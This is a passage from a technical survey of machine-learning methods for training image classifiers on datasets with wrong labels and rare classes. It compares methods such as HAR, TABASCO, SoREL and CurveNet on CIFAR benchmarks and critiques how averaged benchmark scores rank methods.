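Joint noise, which makes wrong labels follow class frequency, spares the rare classes most of this. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* defines the chance that an image of class *i* gets the wrong label *j* as

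γ × n_j / (N − n_i)

where γ is the noise rate, *n_i* and *n_j* are the true class sizes, and *N* is the size of the training set. The table compares the two kinds of noise at 40% for four of the ten classes.

| True class size | Uniform noise: images with the label | Share labelled correctly | Joint noise: images with the label | Share labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,496 | 92% | 4,422 | 68% |
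| 1,077 | 1,142 | 60% | 1,202 | 54% |
| 232 | 635 | 23% | 266 | 52% |
| 50 | 526 | 6% | 58 | 52% |

The imbalance factor measured from the labels falls from 100 to 6.6 under uniform noise, but only to 77 under joint noise. Published descriptions don't always match the formula. *CARE* describes a CIFAR-100 set with 50% joint noise and an imbalance factor of 10, in which 36.0% of the labels are wrong in the large classes and 72.8% in the small ones. Under the formula, joint noise would make about half the labels wrong in every class, whereas uniform noise produces the reported pattern.

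### Weights computed from noisy counts

Inverse-frequency weighting would normally give an image from the smallest class 100 times the weight of one from the largest. When the weights are calculated from labels with uniform noise, the ratio falls to 6.6, and 94% of the extra weight goes to images that actually belong to other classes.

The weights also make wrong labels more influential on pictures from common classes. A picture from the largest class keeps its label with probability 0.64 and gets the smallest class's label with probability 0.04, so the right label is 16 times as common. After weighting, the right label has only 2.4 times the total weight of the smallest class's label. All the wrong labels together make up 71% of the total weight on pictures from the largest class, up from 36% before weighting.

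Weighting by the true class sizes would make matters worse. With a weight ratio of 100, the smallest class's label on pictures of the largest class would have a weight of 0.04 × 100 = 4, against 0.64 for the correct label, so the weighted loss would be lowest for a network that assigns every picture of the largest class to the smallest. Logit adjustment with the true class shares has the same flaw. Both corrections act on the label, and after uniform noise a rare label is weak evidence of what the picture shows.

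In *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 10 and 40% uniform label noise. Plain training reached 34.53% accuracy, compared with 31.30% for LDAM and 29.07% for logit adjustment.

### Regularising more where data are rare or uncertain

In their 2020 paper on uneven noise, Cao and colleagues avoid the choice between raising and lowering a weight. Their method, heteroskedastic adaptive regularisation (HAR), keeps the loss weights equal and varies a penalty on sharp changes in the network's output around each image. "Heteroskedastic" means that label uncertainty varies from one kind of image to another.

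The strength of the penalty comes from a theorem about two classes on a line. The score *f(x)* at each point between 0 and 1 determines the probability of each label, and training minimises

average loss + λ × ∫ ρ(x) f′(x)² dx

The function ρ says how strongly to smooth the score at each point. Let *q(x)* be the density of the data and *I(x)* the variance of the label at *x*, which is zero if the label is certain. With *r* = 1/(*qI*) and *f\** the true score, the theorem gives the error for a growing amount of data, up to a constant, as

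∫ [ λ² r² ((ρ f\*′)′)² + ¼ √r / √ρ ] dx

The first term grows with ρ, because heavy smoothing flattens real features of the curve. The second shrinks with ρ, because light smoothing lets the curve chase wrong labels. (The paper prints *r* with a minus sign, which must be a slip, since the formula takes its square root.)

To find the best ρ, Cao and colleagues divide the line into stretches with constant *q* and *I*, and assume that the true curve bends about equally everywhere. Within a stretch, the first term is then proportional to ρ²r² and the second to √r/√ρ. Setting the derivative to zero makes ρ proportional to r^(−3/5), or (qI)^(3/5). In practice the penalty is a sum over training images, which already counts dense regions more often, so each image's share is ρ divided by *q*:

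strength for one image ∝ I^(3/5) × q^(−2/5)

If a class of 50 images has a label uncertainty of 40% and a class of 5,000 has 5%, the rare class gets a penalty 3.5 × 6.3 = 22 times as strong as the larger class's.

On real images, the method estimates both quantities per class. It trains an ordinary network on half of the training set, then takes each class's error on the other half as *I* and the number of images in the class as *q*. It then trains a new network on the full training set. The penalty becomes the size of the loss gradient with respect to the hidden layers. The procedure takes at most about twice as long as plain training.

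No proof extends the result from a line to photographs. The estimate of *I* also does not separate corrupted labels from class imbalance, since a network makes more mistakes on a rare class even when its labels are right. This does less harm here than in a weighting rule, because both faults require a stronger penalty.

For their main test, Cao and colleagues swapped 40% of the labels between cats and dogs and between trucks and automobiles. They also removed images from those four classes, so the noisy classes were also the rare ones. They trained a ResNet-32 three times per setting.

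| Method | Factor 10: rare, noisy classes | Factor 10: clean classes | Factor 100: rare, noisy classes | Factor 100: clean classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.9 | 94.4 | 18.9 | 94.2 |
| Co-teaching | 30.2 | 88.9 | 15.4 | 86.4 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 48.2 | 91.6 | 14.1 | 91.7 |
| L2RW | 44.3 | 90.1 | 31.2 | 89.7 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 55.4 | 91.7 | 35.6 | 92.3 |
| Equal penalty on all images | 53.9 | 92.1 | 36.7 | 92.4 |
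| HAR | 63.5 | 94.3 | 42.4 | 94.0 |

At an imbalance factor of 100, accuracy averaged over all ten classes is 64.1% for plain training, 69.6% for Meta-Weight-Net and 73.4% for HAR. A well-tuned equal penalty achieves most of the gain on the rare classes at this factor, but it lowers accuracy on the clean classes. The adaptive penalty adds 5.7 points and avoids that loss. At a factor of 10, the equal penalty gains only one point on the rare classes, while the adaptive penalty gains 10.6.

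Methods that discard suspect images did badly. INCV, which applies Co-teaching repeatedly to clean the training set, discarded many correctly labelled images at an imbalance factor of 10. Only 19.2% of the images it discarded had wrong labels, and 29.8% of the rare-class images it kept were still mislabelled. When Cao and colleagues made the clean classes the rare ones instead, accuracy on those classes at an imbalance factor of 100 was 26.1% for HAR, 13.5% for Meta-Weight-Net, 7.9% for plain training and 2.1% for INCV.

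Another experiment tested the effect of wrong weights and penalties on data with noise but no imbalance. Plain training scored 68.6% on the noisy classes, and Meta-Weight-Net scored 75.0%. When Cao and colleagues replaced Meta-Weight-Net's weights with their reciprocals, its accuracy fell to 13.1%. Doing the same to HAR's penalties lowered its accuracy from 80.7% to 73.2%, still above plain training. An error in the estimated noise level therefore reduces accuracy much less when the estimate sets a penalty than when it sets a weight.

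HAR depends on some classes being noisier than others. Hong and colleagues tested it with uniform noise, using an imbalance factor of 100 and 40% wrong labels. It scored 3.8 points higher than plain training on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points lower on CIFAR-100.

### A June 2026 search for better weighting networks

A weighting network can also use more than the loss. Sugawara and colleagues give theirs 64 image features, averaged from one block of a ResNet-32, and the image's given label. Two images with equal losses can then get different weights, which can't happen in Meta-Weight-Net because it computes the weight from the loss alone.

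The larger input may need a larger network, so they searched for a design automatically. The options were one to five hidden layers, 64 to 1,024 units in each, and features from any of the last five of the classifier's 15 blocks. They tried 100 candidates, training each for a full 100 epochs. The first ten were random, and they used the tree-structured Parzen estimator to pick the rest. The estimator splits the designs tried so far into the best 10% and the others, then selects a new design that resembles the first group more than the second. Of the 1,000 trusted images, they used 500 to train the weighting network and 500 to score the candidates, whereas they trained the fixed designs on all 1,000.

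The table gives test accuracy and standard deviation over three runs on CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of 40%. The simple design has one layer of 100 units, and the largest has five layers of 1,024.

| Setting | Simple design | Largest design | Searched layers and units | Searched, with choice of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 20, flip noise | 73.75 ± 0.48 | 75.43 ± 1.73 | 76.72 ± 1.37 | 77.42 ± 1.62 |
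| Factor 100, flip noise | 59.88 ± 3.06 | 65.29 ± 2.77 | 66.72 ± 0.40 | 67.30 ± 1.31 |
| Factor 20, uniform noise | 74.36 ± 1.31 | 73.20 ± 0.63 | 75.07 ± 0.60 | 75.89 ± 0.83 |
| Factor 100, uniform noise | 55.22 ± 2.97 | 58.03 ± 4.93 | 61.50 ± 3.88 | 61.41 ± 3.81 |

The search's gain is clearest under flip noise, where it is 7.4 points at an imbalance factor of 100. That is nearly four standard errors, but using the largest design without a search already gives 5.4 of those points. Under uniform noise at the same factor, the gain is less certain, at 6.2 points with a standard error of 2.8. With only 200 trusted images, the gain under flip noise at a factor of 100 is still 5.9 points.

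At an imbalance factor of 20 with flip noise, the simple design gave images of the three smallest classes weights above 0.6 whether or not their labels were correct. The searched design gave most of the mislabelled images in these classes weights near zero and the correctly labelled ones much higher weights. However, many mislabelled images of the largest classes still had weights close to 1.

On CIFAR-100 the differences nearly disappear. The full search changed accuracy by −0.1 to +0.8 points, which in most settings is about the size of the spread between runs. At an imbalance factor of 100 with 40% noise, the smallest class has about three correctly labelled images, too few for any weighting network to gain much from.

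The comparison omits plain training, the original Meta-Weight-Net with the loss as its input, CMW-Net, logit adjustment and CurveNet, which is based on how each image's loss changes during training. The simple design already uses features and labels as inputs, so the experiment measures what a bigger weighting network adds but not whether features work better than the loss as an input.

### Detecting wrong labels class by class

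Another line of work sorts images into probably correctly labelled and probably mislabelled, instead of giving them continuous weights, and then corrects for the imbalance. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021) began it with RoLT, in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*. RoLT sorts images by distance instead of by the small-loss rule, which is unreliable for rare classes. For each labelled class, it averages the features of the class's images into a prototype and fits two bell curves to their distances from it. It treats the nearer group as correctly labelled, recomputes the prototype from that group alone, and sorts again.

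Suspect images get a blended label that gives equal weight to the network's prediction, the class of the nearest prototype, the given label and a uniform distribution over all classes. The nearest prototype is included because it favours common classes less than the network's prediction does.

Wei and colleagues measured how well distance to the class prototype separates correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 100. With 50% noise, the correctly labelled image was nearer the prototype in 92% of comparisons for classes with more than 100 images, but in only 74% for classes with fewer than 20.

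On CIFAR-10 at the same factor and noise rate, last-epoch accuracy was 27.05% for plain training, 37.05% for Meta-Weight-Net, 40.07% for HAR with late class weights and 54.55% for RoLT. On CIFAR-100, RoLT's last-epoch accuracy (20.45%) was only 1.6 points above Meta-Weight-Net's, and its best-epoch accuracy (20.61%) was slightly below Meta-Weight-Net's (21.24%).

Wei and colleagues' plain-training scores reappear almost unchanged in later joint-noise tables, so the noise they used evidently followed class frequency. Lu and colleagues criticise this kind of noise because it gives every class a similar share of wrong labels. Under uniform noise, a prototype of the smallest class in the opening example would average 32 images that belong to the class with 494 that don't.

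Lu and colleagues' method, TABASCO, chooses between two measures for each class. The first starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the network's probabilities and the given label. They prove that when two images with the same label get similar probabilities for that label, their divergences are also similar, so the divergence separates rare images from mislabelled ones no better than the loss does. They therefore multiply it by the ratio of the network's highest probability to its probability for the given label, up to a cap.

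Suppose a network assigns "truck" a probability of 0.05 for each of two pictures labelled "truck". One is a real truck that the network is unsure about, and its top class gets 0.2, so the multiplier is 4. The other is a cat, and "cat" gets 0.9, so the multiplier is 18 before the cap.

That works for uniform noise, where the true classes of the mislabelled images vary. With one-class flips, the network may learn to give mislabelled and correctly labelled images the same prediction, so the second measure compares features with a class centre computed only from confidently classified images. This centre may represent the mislabelled images. If it nearly coincides with another class's centre that is based on more confident images, TABASCO keeps the images far from the first centre. This rule assumes that flips affect less than half of a class.

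After sorting, the network trains on the kept images with their labels and on the rest without labels. The new divergence accounts for only part of the result. With 40% uniform noise and an imbalance factor of 10, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 83.97% to 85.57%. The methods differed more under flip noise. At 40% flip noise, TABASCO reached 80.57%, DivideMix 69.35% and Meta-Weight-Net 65.49%.

RCAL (2023) also works on the features, which it learns partly by contrastive learning. This method needs no labels and trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. According to *Addressing Long-Tail Noisy Label Learning Problems* (2024), RCAL then tries to recover how each class's features would be distributed without the noise and the imbalance.

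### Combining two specialists

D-SINK, by Hong and colleagues, combines two networks that each handle one fault into a third. One comes from DivideMix and the other from influence-balanced loss, a method for rare classes. If the third network simply imitated both, the old conflict would return, because one discounts the hard pictures that the other emphasises. D-SINK therefore uses the DivideMix network for individual pictures and the other only for the total number of pictures in each class.

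In every batch, the method computes a target for each picture in two steps:

1. For each class, multiply the noise helper's probability by that of the network in training, and take the square root. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4.
2. Rescale the results so that the class totals match the imbalance helper's and each picture's values add up to 1. Alternating between the two conditions 50 times, a procedure known as the Sinkhorn algorithm, satisfies both closely.

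The extra loss then pulls the network towards these targets. Each batch takes about 12% longer, not counting the time to train the two helpers.

On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 10 and 40% uniform noise, Hong and colleagues split the accuracy by class size:

| Method | 30 largest classes | 40 middle classes | 30 smallest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 46.77 | 31.43 | 16.93 |
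| DivideMix | 74.02 | 55.58 | 9.52 |
| Influence-balanced loss | 42.77 | 34.77 | 26.48 |
| TABASCO | 66.03 | 55.12 | 41.24 |
| D-SINK | 68.03 | 57.82 | 44.11 |

DivideMix gains 27 points on the largest classes and loses 7 on the smallest, where it discards too many correct images. Influence-balanced loss shows the opposite pattern. D-SINK uses TABASCO's training loss as its base, so D-SINK itself adds the two to three points shown in the last two rows.

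### SoREL and the effect of learning without labels

Hsieh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoREL*, start with contrastive learning on the training images. They then train a first classifier with the loss

−ln p + 6 × (1 − p)

where *p* is the probability of the given label. They present it as balancing the classes as well as resisting noise. The formula contains no class sizes, however, and since mean absolute error is 2 − 2*p*, it is simply cross-entropy plus three times mean absolute error.

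If the classifier disagrees with an image's label, SoREL adds the classifier's prediction to the given label. It weights the given label in proportion to the probability the classifier assigns to it, times a rarity score of *e* to the power −(*h*/0.2)², where *h* is the class's share of the training set. A class with 40% of the images scores 0.02 and one with 4% scores 0.96. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance factor of 100, even the largest class has less than 5% of the images, so every class scores about 0.95 or more and the rarity score has almost no effect.

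Finally, three classifiers share the frozen features. The first uses ordinary cross-entropy, the second adds the logarithm of each class's size to that class's score during training, and the third adds twice that. The final prediction is the average of their outputs. The class sizes come from the corrected labels, which is sensible because counts from the corrupted labels are misleading.

Hsieh and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on CIFAR-100 with 40% flip noise:

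| Version | Factor 10 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 32.05 | 17.89 |
| Contrastive learning, then cross-entropy | 43.86 | 34.43 |
| Contrastive learning, then the new loss | 47.37 | 34.64 |
| Full method | 51.70 | 35.69 |

At an imbalance factor of 100, contrastive learning alone accounts for 16.5 of the 17.8 points gained. The parts designed for wrong labels and rare classes matter more at a factor of 10, where they add nearly eight points.

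### The same four settings for eleven methods

The next table covers CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with uniform label noise and an imbalance factor of 100. Every row except the last comes from Hong and colleagues, who used an 18-layer ResNet. UNICON (2022) is related to DivideMix and selects images evenly across the classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
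| Plain training | 47.81 | 28.04 | 21.99 | 15.51 |
| Logit adjustment | 52.05 | 42.64 | 22.59 | 16.40 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 45.54 | 40.03 | 20.76 | 14.27 |
| HAR | 51.61 | 37.96 | 20.41 | 15.03 |
| DivideMix | 32.42 | 34.73 | 36.20 | 26.29 |
| UNICON | 67.51 | 59.04 | 34.01 | 27.33 |
| RoLT | 60.21 | 44.36 | 24.11 | 16.59 |
| RCAL | 61.78 | 55.31 | 33.36 | 20.08 |
| TABASCO | 62.76 | 55.49 | 36.92 | 28.50 |
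| D-SINK | 66.43 | 57.80 | 38.66 | 30.42 |
| SoREL | 78.32 | 69.85 | 45.03 | 36.34 |

Meta-Weight-Net is worse than plain training in three of the four settings. Its weights depend only on the loss, and under uniform noise most images labelled as rare classes are mislabelled. Hong and colleagues state that D-SINK is best in all 16 of their settings, but UNICON beats it in both CIFAR-10 columns here. UNICON was designed only for wrong labels, but it selects evenly across classes, which also protects the rare ones.

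SoREL leads the next best method by about 6 to 11 points. Hsieh and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs in each of two stages but copied the competing methods' results from earlier papers, including Lu and colleagues' 100-epoch runs. One copied row also contains an error, since under flip noise three of the four logit-adjustment scores at a factor of 100 are identical to those at a factor of 10. SoREL's lead over plain training is too large for either problem to explain, but its lead over the next best methods is less certain. Even SoREL is weak on the rarest classes. At 60% noise on CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 75.55% on classes with more than 100 images and 20.74% on those with fewer than 20.

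### Starting from a network that already knows the classes

Two 2026 methods start from CLIP, a network trained on many captioned images to give an image and its caption similar features. CLIP can classify CIFAR images without training on CIFAR by choosing the class whose name best matches the image. This reaches 87.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on CIFAR-100. The noise rate and imbalance factor don't affect these results because no training labels are used.

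*CARE* corrects each image's label by combining votes from three sources: CLIP's match between the image and the class names, a version of CLIP's image network fine-tuned on the noisy data, and the given label. Each source may vote for several classes, more for common classes and fewer for rare ones. The votes accumulate over the epochs, and the class with the most becomes the corrected label. Logit adjustment then uses the class sizes counted from the corrected labels.

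*Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* compares the given labels in each batch with the predictions CLIP makes from the class names. If they agree too rarely, it blends the ordinary loss, in random proportions, with one that trains the network to match CLIP's predictions. Otherwise, it uses the given labels unchanged.

The following scores are from *CARE*'s tables for CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 100 and 50% joint noise. ECBS (2024) is the strongest method there that does not use CLIP.

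| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training from scratch | 14.2 |
| RCAL | 30.3 |
| ECBS | 39.1 |
| CLIP without training on CIFAR | 64.4 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with cross-entropy | 63.8 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with logit adjustment | 75.3 |
| The same, with CARE | 76.7 |

CARE leads ECBS by 37.6 points, but its label correction adds only 1.4 points to the same CLIP network with logit adjustment. Pretraining accounts for nearly all the rest of the lead. The method in *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* adds 1.5 points in the same setting. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrupted labels makes CLIP slightly worse than it is without fine-tuning.

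The pretrained network can already distinguish the classes, so it doesn't have to learn what a rare class looks like from the corrupted labels. The class names also provide information that the label noise doesn't affect, as a trusted set does. *CARE* shows how little damage remains. Fine-tuning CLIP on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance factor of 10 gave 84.8% accuracy with the true labels and 79.5% with half of them wrong. Correcting labels without regard to class size reduced the share of wrong labels to 25% but lowered accuracy to 76.8%. CARE's correction left 28% wrong but reached 80.9%, because it repaired more of the rare classes' labels.

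Fine-tuning still fails when label noise is very concentrated. With 60% flip noise and an imbalance factor of 100 on CIFAR-10, most images in each class carry the same wrong label. In *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance*, CLIP fine-tuned with cross-entropy scored 22.4% in this setting. Logit adjustment raised this to 63.1% and text guidance to 74.7%, still 12.5 points below the 87.2% that CLIP reaches without using the labels.

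## One average score for a whole grid of settings

The comparisons so far take one setting at a time, and the best method changes between them. Someone with a real collection of photographs rarely knows how many labels are wrong or how uneven the true classes are, so they can't choose a method from a single column of a table. For this case, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging accuracy over a grid of settings. CurveNet, their own weighting method designed to handle wrong labels and rare classes together, came first on this score.

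### Weighting an image by the history of its loss

An image's current loss is ambiguous, so CurveNet uses its loss throughout training. Jiang and colleagues plotted the average losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images in a large class and in a small one. In the large class, the wrongly labelled images had the higher loss throughout. In the small class, the two averages nearly met after following different paths. While the learning rate was high, the loss of wrongly labelled images stayed level, but that of correctly labelled images rose sharply and then fell quickly.

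The method therefore trains twice. A probing run collects the loss curves:

1. Train a classifier on the whole damaged set with equal weights, and record every image's loss in every epoch. The learning rate rises and falls in cycles, because changes in step size bring out the differences between the curves.
2. Drop the first five values, which depend mostly on the random starting parameters.
3. From each remaining value, subtract the average loss in that epoch of all images with the same label.

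Suppose images labelled "truck" have an average loss of 2.0 in some epoch. Subtracting this average gives −0.5 for a genuine truck with a loss of 1.5, and +0.6 for a cat labelled "truck" with a loss of 2.6. A loss of 1.5 is low for images labelled "truck", but it would look suspicious among images labelled "cat" if their average were 0.3.

The main run then trains the final classifier with sample weights. A small network condenses each curve to 64 numbers, adds 64 learned numbers that depend on the image's label, and turns the sum into a weight between 0 and 1. The network learns from 1,000 trusted images through the same three updates as Meta-Weight-Net. The published code, *CurveNet V1*, builds on the Meta-Weight-Net code. The subtraction in step 3 removes the information that a rare class has high losses overall. The label numbers can restore it, so the network can raise the weight of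 an entire rare class.

CurveNet's input stays fixed throughout training, unlike Meta-Weight-Net's, which is the current loss. CurveNet's weighting network also stops learning at epoch 80 of 200, when the classifier's learning rate first drops, so each image keeps its weight from then on. This should prevent the late drift in weights that Zhang and colleagues (2025) described, but any weights that are wrong at epoch 80 won't be corrected.

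To save time, Jiang and colleagues leave the lowest layers of the classifier out of the weighting update. Leaving out the largest number of layers they tested cut the time from 240 to 42 milliseconds, presumably per step, and lowered mean accuracy over a grid of settings with uniform noise from 82.46% to 81.53%. Probing still requires an additional complete training run.

On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 20 and a noise rate of 40%, the learned weights separated correct from wrong labels in every class, and smaller classes got larger weights. It is unclear how much of this comes from the loss curve, because no experiment replaced the curve with a single loss or left out the label. Dropping the first 60 loss values instead of the first five changed mean accuracy by only 0.04 points, so the beginning of the curve adds little to the later part.

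The trusted images matter more. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 20 and 20% uniform noise, plain training scored 77.89%, Meta-Weight-Net 78.81% and CurveNet 81.61%. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the trusted images with the ten images per class that had the lowest loss in the probing run, CurveNet scored 79.02%. This reduced its gain over plain training from 3.7 to 1.1 points, though it was still slightly ahead of Meta-Weight-Net with the full trusted set.

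### The result on 30 settings

The main comparison used a ResNet-32 on 18 CIFAR-10 settings with flip noise and 12 CIFAR-100 settings with uniform noise. Meta-Weight-Net has separate code for rare classes and for wrong labels, and Jiang and colleagues ran both versions in every setting. O2U-Net discards images with a high average loss over a cyclical training run.

| Method | Mean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Mean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
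|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.49 | 46.76 |
| Class-balanced weights | 63.49 | 42.81 |
| Focal loss | 71.59 | 43.85 |
| LDAM with late class weights | 73.46 | 45.47 |
| Co-teaching | 60.63 | 36.55 |
| O2U-Net | 65.01 | 40.21 |
| HAR | 73.50 | 42.88 |
| Meta-Weight-Net, imbalance version | 71.54 | 49.20 |
| Meta-Weight-Net, noise version | 74.13 | 49.28 |
| CurveNet | 75.70 | 50.49 |

Plain training beats all eight older methods on CIFAR-10 and six of them on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues explain that these methods specialise in one kind of damage, while the average covers every kind. For example, Shu and colleagues (2019) found that class-balanced weights helped when rare classes were the only fault. So the 11 points by which class-balanced weights fall behind plain training here must come mostly from the 12 CIFAR-10 settings with wrong labels.

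Plain training also did unusually well in these runs. On balanced CIFAR-10 with 40% flip noise, it scored 88.45%, against 70.77% in Shu and colleagues' experiment with the same kind of noise and the same network. The noise version of Meta-Weight-Net scored about the same in both papers (88.25% and 87.54%). Measuring plain training at its best epoch instead of its last could produce such a gap, but Jiang and colleagues do not state which epoch they used. With Shu and colleagues' figure, plain training would have been far behind Meta-Weight-Net in this setting.

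### What lies behind the averages

Jiang and colleagues published individual scores for only 12 of the 30 settings. Six of these are CIFAR-100 settings with both corrupted labels and imbalanced classes, the case they designed CurveNet for.

| Imbalance factor, uniform noise | Plain | Meta-Weight-Net, imbalance | Meta-Weight-Net, noise | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20% | 48.03 | 49.71 | 51.12 | 51.93 |
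| 10, 40% | 39.42 | 44.08 | 42.17 | 43.97 |
| 10, 60% | 26.86 | 30.68 | 30.34 | 31.94 |
| 20, 20% | 43.04 | 42.82 | 44.32 | 44.29 |
| 20, 40% | 32.86 | 34.90 | 36.33 | 37.88 |
| 20, 60% | 23.63 | 22.35 | 25.53 | 25.07 |

CurveNet beats the better Meta-Weight-Net version in three of the six settings, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, and loses in the other three by 0.03 to 0.46 points. The paper highlights a gain of 2.98 points at an imbalance factor of 20 with 40% noise, but that is over the imbalance version, and the gain over the noise version is 1.55 points. No spread over repeated runs is given for any of the scores, so we can't tell which of these margins are larger than chance.

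The other six published settings, all on CIFAR-10, have at most one fault.

| Imbalance factor, flip noise | Plain | Meta-Weight-Net, imbalance | Meta-Weight-Net, noise | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, none | 78.13 | 77.55 | 72.12 | 78.71 |
| 100, none | 71.81 | 72.38 | 64.57 | 73.52 |
| 200, none | 65.00 | 63.08 | 58.34 | 65.91 |
| 1, none | 93.06 | 91.78 | 92.99 | 93.23 |
| 1, 20% | 90.30 | 90.29 | 90.80 | 92.01 |
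| 1, 40% | 88.45 | 87.51 | 88.25 | 90.69 |

If both tables describe the same runs, these scores and the averages can be used to calculate CurveNet's lead in the 12 CIFAR-10 settings that the paper doesn't report individually. CurveNet leads the noise version by an average of 1.57 points over 18 settings, or 28.3 points in total. The six published settings contribute 27.0 of those points. That leaves 1.3 points for the other 12, an average lead of about 0.1 points, although ten of them combine corrupted labels with imbalanced classes.

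Most of CurveNet's lead over the noise version on the CIFAR-10 average comes from three settings with rare classes and correct labels, where the noise version was unsuited to the problem and scored 7 to 9 points lower. CurveNet's advantage on this average is therefore that it does not fail when rare classes are the only problem. That is useful when the fault in the data is unknown, but it is weak evidence that loss curves resolve the conflict between handling rare classes and handling wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, nearly two thirds of the lead over the noise version also comes from the six settings with at most one fault.

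CurveNet's best results come from a separate test on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and a wider network, WRN-16-8. Across six settings that combined wrong labels with class imbalance, it beat plain training by 7 to 21 points. Meta-Weight-Net averaged only 0.8 points more than plain training and did worse in two settings, by 3.2 points at an imbalance factor of 10 with 20% noise and by 3.7 points at a factor of 20 with 40% noise. The conference paper labels this the imbalance version of Meta-Weight-Net, but Jiang and colleagues' preprint labels it the noise version. If the conference paper is right, the version compared with CurveNet was not designed for wrong labels.

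### What an average rewards

Mean accuracy over the grid is in the same units as the individual scores, and it equals the accuracy a user can expect if every setting is equally likely. Averaging over the whole grid also keeps a researcher from showing only the settings that suit a method.

Averaging also reduces the effect of chance. If chance shifts the gap between two methods by about two points in each setting, independently, it shifts the average gap over 18 settings by 2/√18, or about half a point. If that guess is right, CurveNet's 1.2-point lead over plain training would be more than twice the chance variation, even with one run per setting.

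The trouble is that a few large differences can outweigh many small ones. Take an invented method that gains 10 points on plain training in 4 severe settings and loses 2 points in the other 14. Its lead in mean accuracy is

(4 × 10 − 14 × 2) / 18 = 0.67 points

so it ranks above plain training although it is worse in 14 of 18 settings. A user whose data have mild faults would lose two points by following the ranking. With three severe settings in the grid instead of four, the methods would tie, and with two, plain training would lead by 0.67 points. The ranking depends on how many severe settings the experimenter chose to include.

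### How the grid sets the ranking

Published results show the same effect. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Loss For Robust Learning*, compared methods on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, using imbalance factors of 10, 50 and 200 and noise rates of 20% and 40%. Across all six settings, HAR averaged 78.15% accuracy and INOLML, which learns from a small trusted set, averaged 77.60%. Without the two settings at an imbalance factor of 200, INOLML leads by 84.35% to 82.74%.

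Some of the same researchers worked on CurveNet and Dynamic Loss, and their later paper tests CurveNet under harder conditions. It uses joint noise and the ten-setting grid of Wei and colleagues, which has imbalance factors of 10 and 100 and noise rates from 10% to 50%. HAR had trailed CurveNet by 2.2 points on the 18-setting CIFAR-10 grid, but led it by 7.2 points on the new grid, with 76.52% against 69.36% at the last epoch. The length of training and the kind of noise also differed, so the grid is only one possible cause of the reversal.

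On CIFAR-100, the ten-setting average puts CurveNet above plain training, 29.83% to 25.41%. Split by imbalance factor, the same scores say something else:

| Last-epoch accuracy, averaged over five noise rates | Plain training | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 10 | 31.41 | 43.36 |
| Factor 100 | 19.40 | 16.29 |

CurveNet was worse than plain training at every noise rate when the imbalance factor was 100. The original CIFAR-100 grid could not show this because it stopped at a factor of 20.

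A grid can also leave out a kind of noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) tested methods on wrong labels that arise from corrupting the images. At low and medium noise rates, the results resembled those of an existing benchmark. At high rates, Co-teaching performed poorly while plain training stayed relatively stable. An average over the existing benchmark would not have shown this failure.

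### Other ways to summarise the same scores

*Dynamic Loss For Robust Learning* reports the score for each setting, so readers can compare different summaries of the same results. Its method, Dynamic Loss, sorts each class's images by loss and learns how much to rely on the labels at each position in the ranking. It also learns a number to add to the classifier's score for each class.

The table covers the ten CIFAR-10 settings at the last epoch. A method's regret in a setting is how far its accuracy falls below that of the best method. Balanced Softmax corrects the scores during training in the same way as logit adjustment. ELR+ and MOIT+ were designed for wrong labels. The ranks are out of ten methods because they also include DivideMix and FaMUS, the sampler that skips layers.

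| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst setting | Settings won | Average rank | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Loss | 79.73 | 67.45 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| HAR | 76.52 | 63.90 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| DivideMix with Balanced Softmax | 71.60 | 46.82 | 0 | 4.3 | 27.3 |
| Balanced Softmax | 69.66 | 46.44 | 0 | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| CurveNet | 69.36 | 48.71 | 0 | 6.1 | 20.9 |
| ELR+ | 69.31 | 44.05 | 0 | 5.2 | 23.4 |
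| MOIT+ | 68.11 | 37.71 | 0 | 4.7 | 31.9 |
| Plain training | 52.73 | 30.02 | 0 | 9.5 | 39.3 |

The top two methods are the same under every summary, but the order below them varies. CurveNet comes fifth of ten by mean accuracy, third by accuracy in its worst setting and seventh by average rank.

Reporting the **worst setting** suits a user who must avoid very poor results, but it uses only one of the ten scores, usually the one from the most damaged data, and a single unlucky run can determine that score.

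The number of settings a method wins ignores the size of the margins and is of little use once one method wins nearly everywhere. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) breaks ties by also counting how often a method comes within 5% of the best. By this count, HAR has five settings, ELR+ four, Balanced Softmax three and CurveNet none.

**Average rank** weights every setting equally, however much the methods' scores differ in it. This favours MOIT+, which came second in three settings but fell 32 points behind the best method in another. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) objects that average rank treats the gap between first and fifth place like the gap between 21st and 25th, though the latter is often negligible. Average rank also depends on which other methods are compared. ELR+ has a better average rank than Balanced Softmax,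 although Balanced Softmax beats it in six of the ten settings. If only these two were compared, Balanced Softmax would have the better average rank.

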